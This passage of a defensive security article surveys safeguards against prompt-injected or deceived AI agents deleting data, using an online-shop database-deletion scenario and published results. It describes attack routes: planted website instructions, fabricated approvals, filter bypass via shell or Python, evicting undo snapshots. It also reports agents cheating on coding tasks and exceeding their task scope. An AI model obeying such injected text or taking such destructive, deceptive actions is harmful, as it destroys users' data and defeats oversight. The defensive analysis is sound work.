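In the order-system case, a website included an instruction for the agent to load an extra package of rules. Loading it fails all the checks because the instruction comes from an outside site, the connector already delivers every order without the package, and no outside site has the right to load rules under the table.

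The researchers compared this rule with four others on their 56 scenarios, allowing two attempts at each:

| Defence | Attack success, ZCode | Attack success, Codex | Tasks completed, ZCode | Tasks completed, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Instruction hierarchy | 17.9% | 12.5% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Verifiable credentials | 12.5% | 17.9% | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| CaMeL, as a prompt | 14.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 83.9% |
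| StruQ, as a prompt | 21.4% | 8.9% | 94.6% | 80.4% |
| Action-authorization separation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Xu and colleagues put the rule, the list and the table in the agent's system prompt, so the model itself has to determine where an action came from, whether a safe alternative exists and what the table permits. A website could invent a reason why the safe path no longer works, and the model would have to assess that claim from its context. The researchers tested the rule themselves with their existing attack and report no attempt to adapt the attack to the rule.

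Every scenario also allowed the agent to finish its task without taking the harmful action, so the 100% completion rate doesn't show how often the rule would block a sensitive action that a legitimate task requires. If the true attack success rate were 5%, a test of 56 cases would still produce no successes about 6% of the time.

The rival defences were also prompts. The original CaMeL and StruQ change the software or the model, so these figures don't measure how well they would do.

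In the online shop, the deletion passes the source check because it comes from the user's account. Whether it counts as necessary depends on how the goal is worded. If the goal is to save money, there are other ways to do it, but if the goal is to delete the database, there are none. The remaining safeguard is the permission table, which covers types of operation rather than individual databases, so the attack succeeds if the table lets engineers delete databases.

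### Limits that software enforces

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its work requires. The shop's agent needs to read tables and add indexes, but it rarely needs to delete a whole database. If its database account lacks permission to do that, the deletion will fail whatever story the agent believes. The token that PocketOS's agent found had no such limit.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a security design that keeps the model in one process and the software that executes its tool calls in another. The design also limits the tools available at each turn by showing the agent only a list of tool groups, from which it loads the ones it needs. This gives limited protection because the main agent chooses its own groups, so a deceived agent can load the deletion tools. The limit is firmer for helper agents, which can't load more tools.

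A limit's effectiveness also depends on where software applies it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, restrictions on the agent's built-in tools didn't cover shell commands, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with a built-in tool could delete it through the shell. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command but not its effect. Such a filter can block the usual delete command but miss a short Python program that deletes the same file. A restriction on the database account avoids this problem because it applies however the agent writes the command.

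Some risky actions are too useful to forbid, so a policy layer can allow each call, block it or hold it for a person's review. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, built such a layer for OpenClaw, along with a filter that looks for injected instructions. The layer applies fixed rules based on the tool, its arguments, the likely effect of a shell command and whether the session has taken in untrusted material.

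The 169 test attacks arrived through emails, group chats, files and web pages. Some used fabricated context, such as an invented trail of reviews or a false claim that someone had already approved the action. With GPT-5.3-Codex, attacks succeeded 27.2% of the time without the defence layer and never with it. Of 899 tool calls from ordinary tasks, the layer held eight for review and blocked one.

Zhao and colleagues wrote seven of the rules for the resources in their own test, such as a cryptocurrency wallet, and warn against generalizing from the result. They tested the defence with only one model. In the 0% result, they also counted attacks held for review as stopped, which assumes that the reviewer refuses them. None of the five attack goals was to delete data.

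### Tracing data to its source

*Agent-Sentry* limits an agent to patterns seen in its earlier legitimate runs. A classifier evaluates each proposed action using the sequence of tool calls and the source of every argument. If the result is inconclusive, software checks whether sensitive values are familiar and come from trusted sources. A language model evaluates the cases that are still unresolved.

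On two existing benchmarks, the system blocked 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also blocked about 5% of legitimate runs. The agent itself reports where each argument came from, and the researchers acknowledge that these reports aren't fully trustworthy on their own.

The safeguard CaMeL keeps an agent's plan separate from the data it reads. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes the plan using only the user's request, and another model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material. An interpreter then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. A web page can therefore supply a value but can't add a step to the plan. The survey reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.

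This separation makes agents less flexible, because they often learn what to do next from what they read. *Agent-Sentry* cites a benchmark of open-ended tasks on which CaMeL completed none. CaMeL also writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features of that language make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

Both systems treat the user as a trusted source. In the shop, the database name comes from the attacker's message, so it counts as trusted. CaMeL would put the deletion into the plan for the same reason.

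### Comparing the stated purpose with the effect

*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) requires a coding agent to declare the type and purpose of each shell command. The software compares the agent's files before and after the command, and records a contradiction if a command declared read-only changed a file. It can refuse some suspicious commands beforehand, but it can prove a contradiction only after the command has run.

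Two open-weight models were given coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Of the 49 runs in which the agent cheated, the comparison with effects detected three. The agents disclosed the cheating in their stated reasons in 44 runs, including those three. The 90% detection rate therefore depends on agents openly describing what they were doing. The test also involved no outside attacker.

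In the shop, the agent would declare that it was making a lasting change to remove a replaced database, and the effect would match the declaration. Investigators could still use the journal afterwards to see that the agent had acted on a claim about the migration.

These safeguards assume different attackers:

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Does it cover a hijacked user account? |
|---|---|---|
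| Action-authorization separation | A malicious website | Only if the permission table denies that user the action |
| LivePI's policy layer | Untrusted messages, files and pages | Only where a rule restricts the action for everyone |
| Agent-Sentry | Instructions in untrusted tool results | No |
| CaMeL | Untrusted data the agent reads | No |
| EPISTEME | An agent that misdescribes its own actions | No |
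| Parallax | An agent wholly under an attacker's control | In principle, because it ignores who gave the order |

### Should the check see the conversation?

Parallax assumes that an attacker may already control everything the model proposes, so its checks ignore the conversation. Fixed rules come first, then pattern matching and a trained classifier. If these are inconclusive, a separate language model checks the action. It receives only the action's type and contents, without any history, user profile or task description, so a false account of the migration can't influence it.

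Fokou tested this by sending 280 harmful tool calls directly to the checks. The default setting blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. One of the three attacks that got through was the deletion of a temporary file, which the evaluating model rated low-risk. The strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. Fokou had found gaps during testing and added rules to close them before recording these results, so a new set of attacks might get through more often.

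Without context, Parallax can't determine whether a database is still in use, so it has to block legitimate deletions, allow harmful ones or pass the decision to a person.

Harm can also come from a sequence of actions. In the patent example from STAC, deleting old archives is ordinary tidying unless an earlier step has removed the original. Parallax carries forward one kind of information, labels that mark sensitive data. These help it detect when a password is about to leave the company, but they don't record whether another copy of a file exists.

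A trajectory monitor could see the sequence of actions, but it would also read the attacker's story. This tradeoff is less severe if the check reads a record of what has actually changed instead of what people have written about it.

### Tracking what is left

*ActGov* (2026) takes this middle course by checking structured records and leaving the full conversation to the model. *Sapien* (2026) uses rules that depend on earlier actions and observed data. For example, an agent asked to refund whoever sent money last week must first list the transactions, and can then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them. *LedgerAgent* (2026) stores the results of successful tool calls in a ledger and checks it before any call that changes something.

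The patent document needs a rule about copies. Let R(d) be the set of stored files from which someone could restore document d, and let X be the files that a tool call would delete. The software should stop the call if it would leave no way to restore the document:

R(d) \ X = ∅

Here R(d) \ X means the files in R(d) that are not in X, and ∅ is the empty set. After the agent compresses the document, R(d) contains the original and the archive. Deleting the original leaves the archive, so the software allows it. Deleting all archives would then leave nothing, so the software stops the call. The rule doesn't use the user's explanation, but it does account for all of the agent's earlier actions. It also works across sessions that share one record.

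Building R(d) takes care. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, track which files derive from which. When an agent creates a file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry L of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

This deliberately overstates a file's ancestry, which may include an input the file hardly used. Overstating ancestry is safe for preventing leaks but dangerous for preventing loss. A one-page summary of the patent application has the application in its ancestry, but nobody could restore the application from it. The software should count a file as a copy only after checking that it can recover the original contents from that file.

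The system built by Hossain and colleagues returns "unknown" when the record is incomplete, instead of treating the action as safe. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their tests. Using it to block actions reduced the rate of harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, but interfered slightly with legitimate work.

In the shop, software can check when the old database last received an order and refuse the deletion if that was within the past week. The attacker's helpful jobs and false claims don't affect the result, provided the agent can't change or delete the evidence. The attacker's first request was to clear out old log files, and a similar request could remove the evidence the check needs.

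These safeguards also depend on where their records and rules come from. LedgerAgent stores what tools return, so a false reply from a migration-status service would go into its ledger. Sapien generates its rules from the user's prompt, which in the shop comes from the attacker. *LEANGUARD* (2026) can prove that it admits only actions its formal policy allows, but the proof doesn't show that the policy includes every necessary rule or that the records are true.

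### What should a person see before approving?

Asking the user to confirm an action doesn't help when the attacker is the user. Parallax can pass an unclear case to a person, and it refuses the action if nobody answers within five minutes. But it sends the request to all the user's connected channels and accepts the first answer, so an attacker with access to one of them could approve the action. For the shop, the request should go to the head of engineering through an account the attacker doesn't control.

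The approver also needs enough information. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions. Each person used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Also the exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
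| Also the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organizing it around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted result was 7.9 points better than with the log, with a range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

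Half of the requests in this study were unsafe. An engineer who sees one attack among thousands of ordinary requests would probably be less alert. Many real approval prompts also show far less information than those in the study. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on one line.

People also tire of approving an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) let people write their own rules for an agent. The agent still carried out 148 actions beyond its task, and users had approved 133 of them when prompted. Of the 140 rules people wrote,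 114 only told the agent to ask later.

Prompts should therefore be rare and specific. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could undo the action. A useful prompt for the shop would show the database's name, the time of its last order, any approval on record, and whether a backup would survive the deletion. The wording "Delete old database?" would repeat the attacker's claim that the database is old.

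### Making deletion reversible

Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome caused damage that nobody could fully undo. Another 29% caused damage that took substantial effort to repair. Public reports probably overrepresent serious losses, and the researchers left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The figures aren't an estimate of how often a company could recover from the shop attack, but they show that recovery often fails when nobody has prepared for it.

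The file system YoloFS holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, and users had to intervene less.

*Cordon* (Chen, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole tasks. It makes reversible changes to a shadow copy, holds back outgoing actions such as messages, and checks their combined effect before releasing them. This could catch a harmful sequence whose individual steps look harmless. In either system, an attacker using the shop engineer's account might be able to give the final approval, so someone else should have to give it.

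Software can also save what it needs to undo a change. *CoAgent* (2026) requires each tool to do this before it makes the change. A tool that deletes a database first saves the table definitions and all the rows, and it comes with a script to restore them. Tools that send email or make payments can't offer this, so the system marks them as unrecoverable. However, CoAgent clears the saved data once the session's work becomes final, and the shop might not discover the loss until after that.

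Parallax keeps file snapshots for up to 30 days, with a default limit of 100 snapshots. If it discards the oldest when it reaches that limit, an attacker could request 100 trivial file changes after the harmful one and push out the snapshot needed to undo the harm. A time limit alone would be harder to exploit. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services report how long an action remains reversible, and that a chain of services report the earliest deadline among them.

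Like making a database read-only, delaying its deletion works well because a failed order can reveal the mistake before any data is gone. The shop could disconnect the old database and wait a week before deleting it, so that staff can reconnect it if the website still needs it. The agent's credentials must not allow it to shorten the delay, and the rule about last copies should also cover any request to empty the store of deleted items.

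Backups protect against losses that get past the delay, but unlike those at PocketOS, they must be in a separate account that the agent can't change. Even with nightly backups, the shop can lose up to a day of orders. Staff should regularly restore a backup to a separate server, start the shop's software with it, and compare the number and dates of the orders with the live system. Until someone has done this, a report that the backup succeeded is another unverified claim.

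### The controls in the online shop

The shop can arrange these controls so that each still helps if the one before it fails:

| Control | What happens to the attack | Cost to honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted database account | The agent can request the deletion but can't perform it | Someone must maintain a separate deletion service |
| Permission table | The engineer's account can't authorize deletion of a live database | Staff must keep roles and database labels up to date |
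| State check | An order from a minute ago stops the request | A monitoring job that still writes to an unused database may cause a false stop |
| Approval by the head of engineering | The approver sees the recent order and that no approval is on record | Work waits for a busy person, who may refuse a legitimate request |
| One-week delay | Orders fail visibly while the old records survive | The shop pays for another week of storage and may have a short outage |
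| Separate, tested backup | Staff restore most of the records | Storage and regular restore tests cost money and time |

The deletion service should repeat the state check just before it acts, because the facts behind an approval may have changed since it was given. The shop can reserve these steps for data it couldn't easily replace, and skip them for tasks like clearing a temporary folder, so that people see few prompts and have time to read them. It also needs a separate procedure for personal data that the law requires it to erase, since long delays and backups would otherwise preserve that data.

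If the head of engineering approves the deletion by mistake, the delay and the backup still limit the loss. If the attacker has stolen that account too, the state check still finds the recent order, unless the account can also switch off the check. The shop should therefore put someone who doesn't approve deletions in charge of changing these controls.
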